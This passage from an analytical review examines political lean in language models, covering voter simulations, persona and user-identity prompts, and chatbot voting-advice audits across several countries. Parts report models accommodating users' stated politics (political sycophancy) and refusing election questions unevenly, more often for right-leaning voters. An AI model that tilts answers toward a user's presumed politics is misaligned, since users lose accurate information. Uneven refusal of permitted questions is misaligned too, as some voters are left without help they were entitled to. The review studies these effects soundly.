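Describing the asker as an "ordinary American" moved the answers only about a thirteenth as far as describing the asker as a conservative did, and most of that shift came from GPT-5. It shifted by 0.143, while the other five models shifted by an average of 0.013. Adapting answers to an asker presumed to be an academic may therefore explain part of GPT-5's default lean, but seems to explain very little of the lean in the others. The models may also predict that an ordinary American wants the Democratic answer, though Törnberg and Schimmel didn't ask them about that asker.

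Another explanation is that the models treat the line as an instruction and follow it. In ordinary writing, the words "As a conservative Republican" usually introduce that person's own opinion, so a model may continue in the same voice even when the sentence asks for the model's view. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this almost certainly contributes. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the line about the Heritage Foundation contains no such phrase and still moved the answers to the right. GPT-5.5 also adapted to Timoneda's simulated users, who only expressed opinions on the topic and never gave a party or ideology.

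Törnberg and Schimmel also argue that models with a firm ideology would resist a conservative cue, whereas in their data the models that leaned furthest left moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80). With only six models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.98. The correlation also can't distinguish accommodation from obedience. If every model simply obeyed an instruction to answer as a conservative, all of them would end up in roughly the same place, and those that started further left would move further.

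A ceiling effect is compatible with both. A model that already sides with Democrats on three quarters of the items has little room to move left, which helps explain why the progressive line had so little effect, but not why the conservative line had so much.

The best reading of the evidence seems to be that models have a default political lean that a strong cue can override. The results clearly rule out a fixed ideology, if that means a model gives the same answers to everyone. Models accommodate people who reveal their politics, but most of the lean remains when the asker reveals nothing. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, found that ChatGPT's answers to an account with no stated views were most similar to those it gave an account with Democratic views.

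### Asking as someone and answering as someone

Voter simulations usually use a persona prompt such as "You are a conservative," which assigns the model the identity it should answer as. "I am a conservative" instead describes the user, so results from experiments with that line don't automatically apply to simulated voters.

In *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024) compared "I am" and "You are" prompts directly. Before each of 418 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, they gave ChatGPT-3.5 one of the two phrases with the name, party, gender, birth year and education of a leading German politician. The table shows how closely the answers matched those of the politician's party. An answer scores 1 if it matches the party's, 0 if it is the opposite, and 0.5 if only one of the two is neutral.

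| Politician's party | No politician | "I am" | "You are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 58.8% | 69.2% | 65.4% |
| Greens | 63.5% | 73.0% | 70.0% |
| SPD (centre-left) | 61.6% | 66.3% | 66.7% |
| FDP (economic liberals) | 53.3% | 62.0% | 61.0% |
| CDU-CSU (centre-right) | 54.7% | 63.4% | 67.8% |
| AfD (far right) | 43.3% | 54.6% | 55.9% |

The two forms had similar effects. Batzner and colleagues had predicted that "You are" would remove the default lean entirely, but it didn't. When the model was told to answer as Alice Weidel of the AfD, its answers agreed more with the CDU-CSU (63.8%) than with Weidel's own party. With "I am", the score rose by similar amounts on both sides of the spectrum, 10.3 points for The Left and 11.3 points for the AfD.

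Batzner and colleagues reasonably prefer to call this personalisation rather than sycophancy, because a questionnaire can't show whether a model is flattering anyone. A model that adapts to any political information in its prompt, no matter whom the information describes, would produce the same table. But ChatGPT-3.5 is an old model, and it may have known these politicians' positions, so the experiment is weak evidence of how current models would play anonymous voters.

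In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) had five models comment on invented news items about policy, such as the effects of stricter air quality rules. One line of the prompt could describe the user as a member of a left, centrist or right political group, and another line in the same prompt could tell the model to adopt one of these identities. Three other models then scored the comments from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

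The persona explained 11–25% of the variation in these scores, and the user's identity explained 4–15%. Combinations of the two explained at most another 4%, so their effects were largely additive. Giving a model a persona changed its starting point but had almost no effect on how far it shifted to accommodate what it was told about the user. However, the prompt gave some encouragement to accommodate the user by introducing the task as an analysis "for a user whose background is provided below".

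This suggests a possible mechanism for moderate agents, though it is still conjecture. Every voter simulation has an asker, even if the prompt doesn't mention one. If the effects of persona and asker add up, a moderate persona that gives the model little political direction will leave in place both the default lean and any accommodation to a presumed researcher. However, Törnberg and Schimmel didn't use personas, and Fu and colleagues measured comments, not votes. One of Fu and colleagues' personas was centrist, but the figures above pool it with the other two, so they don't show whether it stayed in the centre.

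Researchers could test for accommodation by keeping a moderate voter's description the same and changing only who the prompt says commissioned the simulation. If accommodation matters, more of these agents should vote conservative for a conservative client than for a progressive one. Judging by the "ordinary American" results, removing the impression of an academic asker probably wouldn't be enough alone to bring the moderates back to the centre.

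Demographic details have a weak effect both when they describe the user and when they describe a persona, so this finding can be generalized more safely. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues described the user by ideology, race, gender, age and education. Stated ideology changed the answers of every model they analysed, and the gap between liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 to 1.48 points on the five-point scale. None of the other details explained more than about 2% of the variation. Taday Morocho and colleagues found that personas without political information barely improved accuracy.

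### Voting as a person wishes or in that person's interest

A prompt can also change how the model is told to represent the voter. Political theorists distinguish between a delegate, who votes as the people they represent would, and a trustee, who votes for what they judge to be in those people's interest. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested both roles with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. The voters were 100 invented Americans whose biographies GPT-4o wrote.

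In the delegate condition, the model predicted how the person would vote on a proposal. In the trustee condition, it didn't vote directly. It scored from 0 to 100 how good a yes and a no would be for that person in the short term and in the long term. One version of the method then combined the scores for each option:

U = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score,

where α is the weight given to the short term. The vote is yes if U is higher for yes than for no. Another version used scores for six consecutive five-year periods.

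One of the invented voters, Maria, is a Republican who cares for her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude voted against universal healthcare. As her trustee, it gave a yes 55 points in the short term and 70 in the long term, and gave a no 75 and 50. The two options are equal when

55α + 70(1 − α) = 75α + 50(1 − α),

which gives α = 0.5. Maria's vote therefore changes to yes as soon as the long term counts for more than half.

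Fulay and colleagues also recorded how each model voted without a voter's profile, and these default votes were mostly liberal. On ten contested topics, including immigration, abortion and the minimum wage, the trustee's votes matched the default more often than the delegate's did when the trustee gave more weight to the long term. Agreement rose from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o, from 62% to 73% for GPT-4o mini, from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 65% to 78% for Claude Haiku. Nearly all of the change came from Republican profiles.

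| Voters | Number | Delegate's agreement with the default | Long-term trustee's agreement with the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 36 | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 25 | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 39 | 92% | 86% |

Fulay and colleagues interpret this as bias, because a model told to judge what is good for someone relies more on its own views. The same tendency looks like an improvement on topics where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and water fluoridation, because the models' own views already match the experts'. On these topics, Republicans' agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87%.

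The trustee results may have causes other than bias. The trustee prompt asks how a policy would affect one person, and a universal pension offers that person an obvious benefit, while its cost in taxes is easier to overlook. The wording of the proposal also matters. As a trustee, Claude Haiku supported a pension for everyone over 65 in 100% of cases but rejected the opposite proposal, that people should earn their pensions individually, in only 28%. Political conviction can't explain both results, since a model committed to universal pensions would have rejected the alternative. The trustee condition also changed the task, the answer format and the time horizon together, so it doesn't isolate a cause as cleanly as changing a single line about the asker does.

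The most relevant figure for moderate agents is the 78% for independents in the delegate condition. The prompt in that condition asked the model only to predict a person's vote, not to judge what was best for them, yet independents were still about four fifths of the way from the Republicans' 19% to the Democrats' 92%. An instruction to answer "not from the AI's perspective" targets the model's own judgement, but these votes were close to the default even though the prompt hadn't asked for that judgement.

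This is consistent with default filling but doesn't prove it. GPT-4o may have given the 25 independents left-leaning biographies, in which case the predictions could accurately reflect the text. Real independents may also favour several of these policies. Because the voters are invented, there are no real votes to compare with the predictions. Repeating the delegate condition with profiles of real independents whose answers on the same policies are known would show how much of the 78% is error.

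## Chatbots given voter profiles or real ballots

Invented voters are less of a problem when the profile determines the right answer. A list of someone's positions on taxes, asylum and farming can be matched to the party whose positions are closest, and websites known as voting advice applications have done this since the mid-2000s. Some people now ask a chatbot instead. In a survey of 1,220 Dutch citizens by de León, Votta and colleagues, one in ten said they were likely to ask an AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues, as did 17% of those aged 18 to 34. Recommending a vote and predicting one are different tasks, but both require the model to get from a description of a person to a name on a ballot.

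### Two parties that absorb the rest

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat eight days before the general election of 29 October 2025. According to its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), the authority took statements from two established voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer, and built profiles that matched the positions of particular parties. It asked each chatbot for the three best parties for each profile, then checked whether the advice matched the party on which the profile was based.

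Reports differ on the number of profiles. Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives 1,500, while *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) gives 200 for each party in parliament, or 3,000 for fifteen parties. Both totals could be right if each voting aid supplied 1,500.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP warns* (2025) reports that in over 56% of cases, the chatbots put first either the PVV, the anti-immigration party of Geert Wilders, or GroenLinks-PvdA, the joint list of the Greens and Labour. With one chatbot, the figure was over 80%. If every party had the same number of profiles and every profile had received its own party, the two would have come first in 2 of 15 cases, or 13%. The centrist Christian Democrats (CDA) almost never came first, even when the profile matched their positions exactly. The same was true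 of the farmers' party BBB, the orthodox Protestant SGP and DENK, a party with many supporters of migrant background.

The Dutch privacy authority describes a vacuum-cleaner effect, in which GroenLinks-PvdA took most of the left-wing, progressive profiles and the PVV took most of the right-wing, conservative ones. This differs from a progressive pull, which would move profiles from the right and the centre toward the left. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the PVV at 30% and GroenLinks-PvdA at 25%, so the larger share went to the right.

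A measure of average lean would not show that a chatbot assigns too few voters to centrist parties. Suppose that of 100 voters, 30 belong with a left-wing party, 40 with a centrist one and 30 with a right-wing one. If a chatbot assigns 60 to the left, 15 to the centre and 25 to the right, the left's 35-voter lead over the right makes the bias obvious. If it assigns 50 to each side and none to the centre, the left and right are level, as they should be, but the chatbot has given 40 people the wrong party. The moderate-to-progressive rate has the same weakness, which matters for simulations such as Kang's, where third candidates get too few votes.

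The Dutch result resembles label exaggeration more than default filling. The profiles were full of political positions, so the chatbots had little to fill in. They seem to have matched each profile to a political side and then named that side's best-known party. The chatbots could still have leaned progressive by assigning most of the CDA's profiles to GroenLinks-PvdA, since the 30% and 25% totals don't show which parties they chose for centrist voters.

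### Well-known parties and clear-cut ones

The simplest explanation is prominence. The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA led the forecasts, so text about Dutch politics presumably mentions them a great deal. A model that combines how well a party fits with how often it has seen the party named would behave roughly like this:

P(party | profile) ∝ P(profile | party) × P(party).

As an invented example, suppose a profile fits the CDA three times as well as GroenLinks-PvdA, but GroenLinks-PvdA appears four times as often in the model's training text. Multiplying fit by frequency gives the CDA a score of 3 and GroenLinks-PvdA a score of 4. A model that always returns the most likely answer will then recommend GroenLinks-PvdA every time, which is how a party could lose even the voters who match it exactly. Nobody has counted how often these parties actually appear in the training text.

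One Dutch result suggests that prominence isn't the only cause. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien report that the chatbots also recommended JA21 surprisingly often, though it is a fairly young right-wing party with much less media coverage. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project at the data protection authority, told them that a chatbot may choose a party that fits the user's side and "seems like a safe choice", and may fail to tell similar parties apart. His account describes the errors well but doesn't explain why JA21 did better than older, better-known parties.

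A German test with real voters gives more to work with. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, took 6,022 people who had voted in the federal election of 2025 and gave Gemini 3 Flash their positions on taxes and spending, immigration, and climate policy, along with how much each issue mattered to them. The model saw no party, age or education. As a benchmark they scored every party with a formula of the kind that voting aids use:

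score of party j = −Σ wᵢ |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|

Here xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, zᵢⱼ is party j's position on that issue as rated by political scientists, and wᵢ is how important the issue is to the voter. The party with the score closest to zero wins.

Gemini chose the same party as the formula for just under 70% of the voters. If they had followed its advice, just over half would have voted for a party closer to their views on these three issues than the one they actually chose, and just over 12% for a party further away. The gains were largest for people with little education or interest in politics. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the voters, while the formula recommended it to 19–20% and 15% said they had voted for it. Gemini recommended the Left party to under 2%, compared with 5% for the formula.

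As in the Netherlands, most of the wrong recommendations were still for parties on the correct side of politics. The extra AfD recommendations went mainly to people whom the formula had matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the economically liberal FDP, and most of the voters the Left party lost were directed to the SPD. The main exception was a sizeable group that Gemini moved right, from the SPD to the CDU/CSU.

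Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may simply be better represented in the training text. That is hard to square with their own results, because the CDU/CSU lost voters to the AfD and is hardly an obscure party. Another of their suggestions is more promising. Political scientists have long debated whether voters prefer the nearest party or the one that pushes hardest in their direction. Under the second, "directional" rule, a party's score on an issue is

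(x − n)(z − n),

where n is the neutral point. Take immigration, on a scale from 1 to 11 with a neutral point of 6, and a voter at 8. A party at 8 is a perfect match under the nearest-party rule. Under the directional rule it scores 2 × 2 = 4, and a party at 11 scores 2 × 5 = 10. A party exactly at the neutral point scores zero with everybody, so it can never be anyone's favourite unless all the others are on the wrong side. If chatbots reason this way, mild opponents of immigration will get the AfD, and a party such as the CDA will almost vanish.

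The directional rule fails on the left, though, where it should have favoured the Left party over the SPD. A combination might do better. Perhaps a model names the party most strongly associated with the stated opinion in its training text, which isn't always the party mentioned there most often. For opposition to immigration, that would be the AfD in Germany and the PVV in the Netherlands, with JA21 as another clear-cut case. Replacing the party names with letters and listing each party's positions would test this conjecture, because associations with the names could then no longer affect the choice.

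In Denmark, chatbots did recommend a centrist party. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a test in which researchers built fictitious voters from politicians' answers to a candidate questionnaire. The chatbots recommended three parties disproportionately often: the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance. Some models never put the Conservatives, the Denmark Democrats or Venstre first. Venstre is one of the country's oldest and largest parties, which is further evidence against the idea that chatbots favour prominent parties. Its name might have hurt it, because it means "left" although the party is centre-right, and a model trained mostly on English text might handle "the Moderates" more easily. But that wouldn't explain the result for the Conservatives, whose name is equally plain.

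### Japan's Communist Party and the open web

The advice of chatbots that can search the web may depend on the pages they can open as well as on their training text. *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) gives this explanation for a result from Japan. In the week before the Lower House election of 8 February 2026, Miyazaki and Hall asked five models which of eleven parties a voter should support. The models were GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one of which could also search posts on X.

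Each prompt gave the voter's gender, region and type of area, and at most one political opinion. The opinions covered twelve issues, with one left-leaning and one right-leaning opinion on each. A control prompt with no opinion brought the total to 25 conditions. Combining these with two genders, two types of area and eleven regions gave 1,100 prompts per model per day. Four models ran for seven days and one for five, producing 36,300 answers.

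A single opinion usually determined which party a model recommended. Opposing a change to the constitution raised the probability that a model recommended the Japanese Communist Party by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Supporting the change raised the probability for the governing Liberal Democrats by 50 to 68 points. Left-leaning opinions on defence spending, nuclear power and a proposed espionage law also led models to recommend the Communists, while opinions on economic issues such as the consumption tax led to recommendations for a wider range of parties. Demographic details changed the probabilities by at most 7 points. Four stronger models tested in March, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, behaved the same way.

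Two smaller parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, hold equally left-wing positions on several of these issues, and the Centrist Reform Alliance is a larger party to the left of centre. So neither closeness on the issues nor size explains why the Communists won. Miyazaki and Hall point to the party's newspaper, Akahata, which is free online and formatted like an ordinary news site, while major Japanese newspapers have set up technical barriers against AI crawlers. The party's site was among the most cited. In a separate test, the models sometimes classified parties' own news pages as independent journalism, and turning on web search didn't reliably improve their accuracy.

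The study's own figures don't support this account well, though it is plausible. GPT-5 Mini relied on party websites most, with parties as the main type of source in 42% of its answers. Grok relied mainly on national newspapers (48% of answers without X and 41% with it), yet it had the largest swings toward the Communists. If reading the party's site caused the recommendations, GPT-5 Mini should have had the larger swings. The newspapers' barriers also can't have been very tight, given how often Grok cited them. A citation doesn't show that a page influenced the answer either, because a model may pick a party first and then look for a page about it.

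The cleanest evidence on the effect of sources comes from the two versions of Grok, which differ only in what they can search. Letting Grok search X lowered the Liberal Democrats' share by 1.4 points and the Communists' by 1.0, and raised Reiwa's by 1.9. Sources therefore have an effect, but in this comparison it was tiny beside swings of 50 points or more. However, adding X isn't the same as removing Akahata. Miyazaki and Hall also repeated the experiment with web search turned off, but they leave separating the effects of training and search to future work.

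The design may explain part of the result. A real voter who opposes changing the constitution also has views on taxes, wages and foreign policy, which would favour some left-wing parties over others. When a prompt contains only one opinion, the model can base its choice only on which party is best known for that opinion, and the Communists have campaigned for the postwar constitution for decades. The association between an opinion and a party name, which may also explain the AfD's surplus in Germany, would produce the same concentration here even if open websites had no effect.

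The control prompts are the study's most useful evidence on default filling. They described a voter with no stated politics, much like Kang's bare prompt, and the models didn't generally shift to the left.

| Model | Refused | Liberal Democrats | Communists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | – | 47.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 55.3% | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 4.9% | 1.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, web only | 0% | 49.8% | 1.6% |
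| Grok 4.1 Fast, web and X | 0% | 40.7% | 0.0% |

Three of the five models gave the conservative governing party between 41% and 50% of their recommendations. GPT-5 Mini is a partial exception. Excluding refusals, it recommended the Communists in about 16% of cases (7.3 / 44.7) and the Liberal Democrats in about 10%. Each row is based on only 216 to 306 answers, so small differences mean little.

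Refusals can also bias the advice. GPT-5 Mini refused 21% of voters with a right-leaning opinion and 16% of those with a left-leaning one. For right-leaning opinions on foreign workers, it refused 38%. Dropping these refusals from a simulation would remove a larger share of voters with right-leaning opinions than of those with left-leaning ones.

### Real accounts before the US midterms

All these tests used prompts with no user history, but ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations when they ask about an election. The last section described how strongly a line such as "As a conservative Republican" changes a model's answers. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project, measured what happens when the model has to infer the user's politics from earlier conversations.

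The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races (Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine) in the four days before the November 2026 midterms. A browser extension sent election questions through each person's own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two other models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to 3 (favours the Republicans). Neither model was told whether memory had been on.

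ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice, so some difference between the two settings would appear even if memory did nothing. The researchers therefore subtracted the normal variation:

memory effect = average gap between answers with and without memory − average gap between answers in the same setting.

This came to 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, turning memory on moved the answers 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points, toward the user's own party.

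A shift that small would not be noticeable in a single conversation. The two examples that the researchers print show much larger shifts, of 3 and 1.5 points. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory. With memory, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. A Republican in Ohio who asked about prescription drug costs got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. Most users must therefore have seen very little change, or changes in both directions. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about whom to vote for recommended a candidate outright, both with memory on.

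The project calls its analysis preliminary and warns that the numbers may change. The sample has 160 people and the result is significant only at the 5% level, so the true shift toward the user's side could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. People who let an extension ask questions in their account may also differ from other users. On the other hand, ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and rough location even with memory off, so the comparison may leave out some of the personalisation.

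The audit is still a useful check on experiments that announce the user's party, because real users seldom do this and chatbots seem to accommodate them far less. A researcher who runs agents through a personal account with memory on, rather than through a fresh connection for each agent, may be adding a little of their own politics to every simulated voter.

### Left on a questionnaire, centrist on a ballot

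The strongest evidence against a general progressive default comes from Switzerland, where citizens vote on national proposals up to four times a year. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, the independent researcher Joel Barmettler gave models 48 proposals from referenda held between March 2021 and March 2026. On the Smartvote questionnaire, the same models had agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens. The main test gave each model the German summary from the government's official booklet and asked for a yes or a no. It included nine leading models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of these questions, which left eight.

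Barmettler ranked the six main parties from left to right and, for each model, correlated this order with the model's agreement with each party. A negative correlation means that the model agrees less with parties further to the right. The average correlation was −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referenda, though no model's referendum correlation was clearly different from zero. The correlation rose for all eight models, which gives the lowest p-value the test allows with so few models (2/2⁸, or 0.008).

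Agreement fell most with the left, by 37 points for the Social Democrats and 33 for the Greens, compared with only 6 for the centre-right FDP. The models had been 4 points closer to the Social Democrats than to the Centre party on the questionnaire, but were 22 points closer to the Centre on the referenda. Some of the overall fall comes from the scoring. On the questionnaire, a model that answers "rather yes" where a party answers "yes" still gets 94% agreement, while on a ballot every difference counts in full. That would lower all the scores, but it wouldn't by itself move the highest agreement from the left to the centre.

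Barmettler suggests that models endorse progressive principles in the abstract and become cautious when they face a specific bill with costs. The details of the votes suggest more than one kind of caution. The table gives the results for the German summaries. Where the published table doesn't name the model beside its match with the national result, the match follows from the number of votes.

| Model | Voted yes | Matched the national result |
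|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 95.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 85.1% |
| Command A | 50% | 79.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 72.9% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 69.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 60.4% |

Grok and Mistral mostly voted no, about as often on progressive proposals as on conservative ones. This habit alone can look like a move to the centre-right, because 23 of the 48 proposals were progressive and 17 were conservative. A program that always votes no would agree with a consistently left-wing party on 17 of these 40 proposals (43%) and with a consistently right-wing party on 23 (58%). Similarly, a habit of voting yes in the European Parliament could look like a progressive lean.

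GPT-5.4 and Claude have the opposite problem. They matched the national result on 47 and 46 of the 48 proposals, including 12 of the 13 where the winning side got 55% or less. If a close referendum is a coin toss for a model that doesn't know the outcome, the chance of getting at least 12 of 13 right is

(13 + 1) / 2¹³ ≈ 0.2%.

These two models probably remembered many of the results, which could explain their move toward the centre. Barmettler acknowledges that they may have remembered them but argues that memory couldn't explain the move, because knowing the outcome doesn't determine which party a model agrees with. But a model that repeats the results will agree with each party exactly as often as that party was on the winning side, and GPT-5.4's agreement with any party can differ from this by one vote at most. Parties near the centre tend to be on the winning side more often, so a model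 with a good memory would look centrist whatever its own leanings.

Barmettler checked for memory by comparing referenda held before and after a model's release, but this check can't settle the question. It covers only models with at least eight referenda after their release, and figures are reported for two of them. Command A's match fell from 80% to 75%, and Llama's fell from 75% to 62.5%. With only eight later votes each, those drops could easily be chance. GPT-5.4, the most suspicious case, is too recent to test this way.

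DeepSeek fits neither explanation, since it voted yes about half the time and matched the result less often than most models. It agreed with the government's recommendation on 89.1% of the votes and with the Centre party on 88.4%. Barmettler reads this as centrism rather than deference to the government, but the two figures are too close to tell which it is, especially as the government writes the booklet. Either way, DeepSeek's votes are the best sign that a model can lean left on a questionnaire and still side with the centre on a ballot for reasons other than memory or a habit of saying no.

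Language also affected the answers. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 98% of the proposals, while Mistral did so on only 50%. Mistral voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German and on 82% of those it answered in Romansh, so its lean in one language does not reliably predict its lean in another.

### The default vote depends on the ballot

The Swiss models had no persona, and the ballots named no parties or candidates, so the experiment doesn't test moderate agents directly. But it undermines an assumption behind many arguments about them, that a model which gives left-leaning answers to a questionnaire will cast left-leaning votes when nothing in the prompt prevents it. Barmettler found that a model's place on the questionnaire didn't predict its direction in the referenda. The shift in all eight models is much stronger evidence than this lack of correlation,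 which rests on only eight nearly identical sets of questionnaire answers.

The Korean landslides and the Japanese control prompts also suggest that a default vote needn't match a model's lean on policy. The American evidence for a progressive default vote is more consistent, but a stable default is unusually easy to form when there are only two parties to choose from and both appear often in the training text.

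The left lean in chatbots' opinions is well established, but their default vote is progressive only on some ballots. Default filling can occur whatever the default vote is. Where the prompt left a gap, models usually filled it with progressive votes in South Korea, but in another country or language they could fill it with votes for the government, for the best-known party on each side, or for no change. A researcher can find out which by running the actual ballot without a persona, in the language of the simulation, before giving any agent a description.

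## Rewritten prompts: what they fix and what they leave

Once researchers know how a model votes by default, they can try to write a prompt that overrides it. In the best-documented attempt, Kang's rewritten prompt cut the average error from 36.8 to 7.1 points and the moderate-to-progressive rate from 82% to 59% across ten runs of five Korean elections.

### Four changes at once

Kang lists four changes:

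- The descriptions of partisan agents name a party. A conservative agent "tends to feel affinity toward People Power Party affiliates", and progressive agents get an equivalent line.
- Moderate agents get a description of a voter who supports no party and has voted for both camps.
- An instruction tells the model to judge as a real Korean voter with this profile would, "not from the AI's perspective".
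- The election-day message tells conservatives to prefer conservative candidates, progressives to prefer progressive ones, and moderates to compare both fairly.

The rewritten prompt includes party names because South Korea's main conservative party has changed its name several times since 2012, and a model may not connect an older name with today's party. The line about the AI's perspective is meant to keep the model's opinions out of the agents' choices. The description of moderates and the election-day message tell agents how to choose.

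Nobody knows which change altered the results, because Kang introduced all four together, along with a statement of each agent's orientation, which the bare prompt seems to have lacked. Testing all 16 combinations of the four changes on the same ten cases would separate their effects. This would take 160 runs, or about $40 at 25 cents a run.

| Election | Model | Moderates voting progressive, bare → rewritten | Error in points, bare → rewritten | Right winner, bare → rewritten |
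|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 presidential | Qwen3 | 99% → 95% | 31.6 → 13.3 | yes → yes |
| 2017 presidential | EXAONE | 75% → 91% | 18.8 → 12.5 | yes → yes |
| 2020 Assembly | Qwen3 | 100% → 56% | 46.5 → 5.3 | yes → no |
| 2020 Assembly | EXAONE | 99% → 67% | 44.8 → 4.1 | yes → yes |
| 2022 presidential | Qwen3 | 98% → 45% | 48.2 → 2.1 | no → yes |
| 2022 presidential | EXAONE | 86% → 28% | 26.1 → 6.4 | no → yes |
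| 2024 Assembly | Qwen3 | 2% → 44% | 49.1 → 4.4 | no → no |
| 2024 Assembly | EXAONE | 100% → 63% | 46.4 → 3.3 | yes → yes |
| 2025 presidential | Qwen3 | 70% → 74% | 15.5 → 7.1 | yes → yes |
| 2025 presidential | EXAONE | 96% → 32% | 41.3 → 12.5 | yes → no |

Each prompt produced the correct winner in seven of ten runs. The rewritten prompt corrected both runs of the close 2022 race but got the winner wrong in two runs where the bare prompt had been right. The average is 59%, but single runs range from 28% to 95%. Without the two runs of the 2017 race, in which a centrist candidate took a fifth of the real vote, the average is 51%, and single runs still range from 28% to 74%.

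### How much the partisans contributed

In two runs, the error fell even though the moderates moved further toward the progressive candidate. With EXAONE in 2017, the share of moderates voting for that candidate rose from 75% to 91% while the error dropped by 6 points. With Qwen3 in 2025, the share rose from 70% to 74% while the error halved. The improvement must have come from the partisan agents, who had voted like everyone else under the bare prompt.

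The formula for the moderate vote, P = 0.26 + 0.48m, assumes that partisans are fully loyal. It should match the simulated totals after the rewrite only if the partisans did vote that way.

| Run | Moderates voting progressive (m) | Progressive total by the formula | Simulated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 2017 | 95% | 71.6% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3, 2022 | 45% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3, 2024 | 44% | 47.1% | 47.0% |
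| Qwen3, 2025 | 74% | 61.5% | 61.3% |
| EXAONE, 2025 | 32% | 41.4% | 41.6% |

Partisans were almost certainly close to 100% loyal. The prompt told them to vote for their own side, and although equal numbers of defectors in each direction could also produce the match, such exact cancellation in all five runs is hard to believe.

Qwen3's run of the 2020 Assembly election is an exception. The formula gives the Democratic Party 52.9%, but the party got 45.5% in the simulation. The conservative total fits well (47.1% by the formula, 46.4% in the simulation), and about 8% of the simulated votes went to neither party, so some progressive agents probably chose a smaller party on their own side.

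Real partisans are less loyal, as the National Barometer Survey showed, so the rewrite got rid of the landslides partly by adding label exaggeration.

By a rough calculation, if the partisans had become fully loyal while the moderates kept voting as they did under the bare prompt, the average error in the eight runs outside 2017 would have fallen from 39.7 points to about 19. The moderates' new votes account for the rest of the drop, to just under 6. Changing the moderates' votes first in the calculation makes their share of the improvement somewhat larger, but either way roughly half of the gain came from partisans. A prompt that only told each agent which side it was on might have achieved much of the partisans' share.

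### Moderates who follow a script

Besides stating an orientation, the prompt for moderates includes a history of voting for both camps and an instruction not to lean toward either. If the agents then split evenly, that result partly reflects the researcher's own assumption. Kang treats votes near 50/50 as what genuine swing voters would produce, but the simulation can't provide evidence for that if the prompt calls for such a split.

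Changing the script would test whether the description determines the vote. The evidence would be moderates "who have usually voted Democratic" choosing the Democrats 70% of the time and moderates "who have usually voted conservative" choosing them 30% of the time. Following the script can't be the full explanation, though, because the same script produced rates from 28% to 95%.

An even split among moderates may not be accurate either. In the Gallup Korea poll that Financial News reported shortly before the 2025 election, 61% of moderates backed Lee Jae-myung against Kim Moon-soo. Under the bare prompt, support for Lee among both models' moderates was above the poll figure, by an average of 22 points. Under the rewritten prompt, it was 13 points above the poll for Qwen3 and 29 points below for EXAONE, an average error of 21 points.

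By this benchmark, the rewrite barely improved accuracy for moderates in 2025. It mostly replaced two errors in the same direction with two in opposite directions. The correct rate may differ for the simulation's moderates, who include people who answered "don't know". If it were 50%, the rewrite would have cut the average error from 33 points to 21, which is a real improvement but still a large error for the group that decides the election.

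### The same prompt in different models

The contrast between Qwen3 and EXAONE in 2025 is Kang's clearest evidence that a prompt doesn't work equally well in every model. With the same agents and the same wording, Qwen3 gave Lee Jae-myung 61.3% and EXAONE gave him 41.6%. Among moderates, Lee received 74% in Qwen3 and 32% in EXAONE. Moderates make up 48% of the electorate, so this 42-point difference accounts for 20 points in the total, which is the whole gap between the models.

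Kang describes Qwen3 as 11.8 points too progressive and EXAONE as 17.2 points too conservative. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the first is the excess for Lee and the second is the excess for Kim Moon-soo, in a simulation that left out a third candidate. Lee got 54.5% of the real votes cast for the two main candidates. Compared with that share, Qwen3 overestimated Lee's support by about 7 points and EXAONE underestimated it by about 13.

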